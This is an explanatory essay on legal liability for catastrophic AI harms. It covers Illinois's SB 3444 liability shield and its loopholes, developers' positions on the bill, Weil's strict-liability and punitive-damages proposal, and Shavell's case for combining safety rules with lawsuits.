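Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have blocked most suits over the worst attacks, while other legislators were trying to make developers disclose more. A developer that qualified would not have been liable for critical harms, including those from CBRN weapons, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it generally would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and follow the protocol before release. It could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's code or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

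Oddly, the shield would have protected a careless developer from lawsuits by the families of 160 victims but not by the families of 60, because critical harm began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The definition of critical harm also covered only harm that a model had "caused or materially enabled". A careless developer could therefore have argued that its model hadn't enabled the attack and, if the court found that it had, used that finding to claim the shield.

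OpenAI supported the bill, saying the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the state of mind behind a harm typically doesn't matter when a company's activity is highly dangerous, and that plaintiffs would find it very hard to prove intent. Recklessness might be easier to prove against a developer whose own tests had revealed the danger.

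In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support the liability provision and had previously been silent about it. Transformer contrasts this with an earlier statement by the bill's sponsor, who called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The provision did not become law. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May without a floor vote, and the state enacted SB 315 instead.

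### Liability afterwards or rules beforehand

In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should treat the training and release of advanced models as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and a company that must pay for harm its models cause has a reason to find precautions no regulator has thought of. Weil called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" and, according to Munis, has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability.

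Weil's proposal also deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion.

*expected harm: 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million*

*expected payment: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million*

The developer has no financial reason to care about the other $450 million. Weil would recover that amount through punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. If such an attack has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the punitive award would need to be $9 billion ($450 million divided by 0.05).

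This works only if the smaller attack comes first and is much more likely than the disaster. If the smaller attack had only a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, the award would have to be $90 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. The award might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller attack killed 60 people and the families received $600 million, a punitive award of $9 billion would be 15 times the compensation.

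The economist Steven Shavell made the general case for setting safety rules in advance in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand the risks better than officials do, but poorly when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a suit. Both weaknesses apply here. If only one family in four with a just claim could prove the model's contribution, developers would expect to pay a quarter of what they owed, and their limited assets could reduce that further. Safety rules that apply before a model's release don't depend on that proof.

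Shavell's reasoning supports using both rules made in advance and lawsuits after harm. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to choose carefully. A rule made in advance could also help courts decide later suits more accurately, for instance by requiring developers to keep every released version of a model and any conversation that their monitoring flags for weapons risk. Keeping only flagged conversations would miss attackers who hid their purpose well, but keeping all conversations would expose millions of innocent users to searches and leaks.
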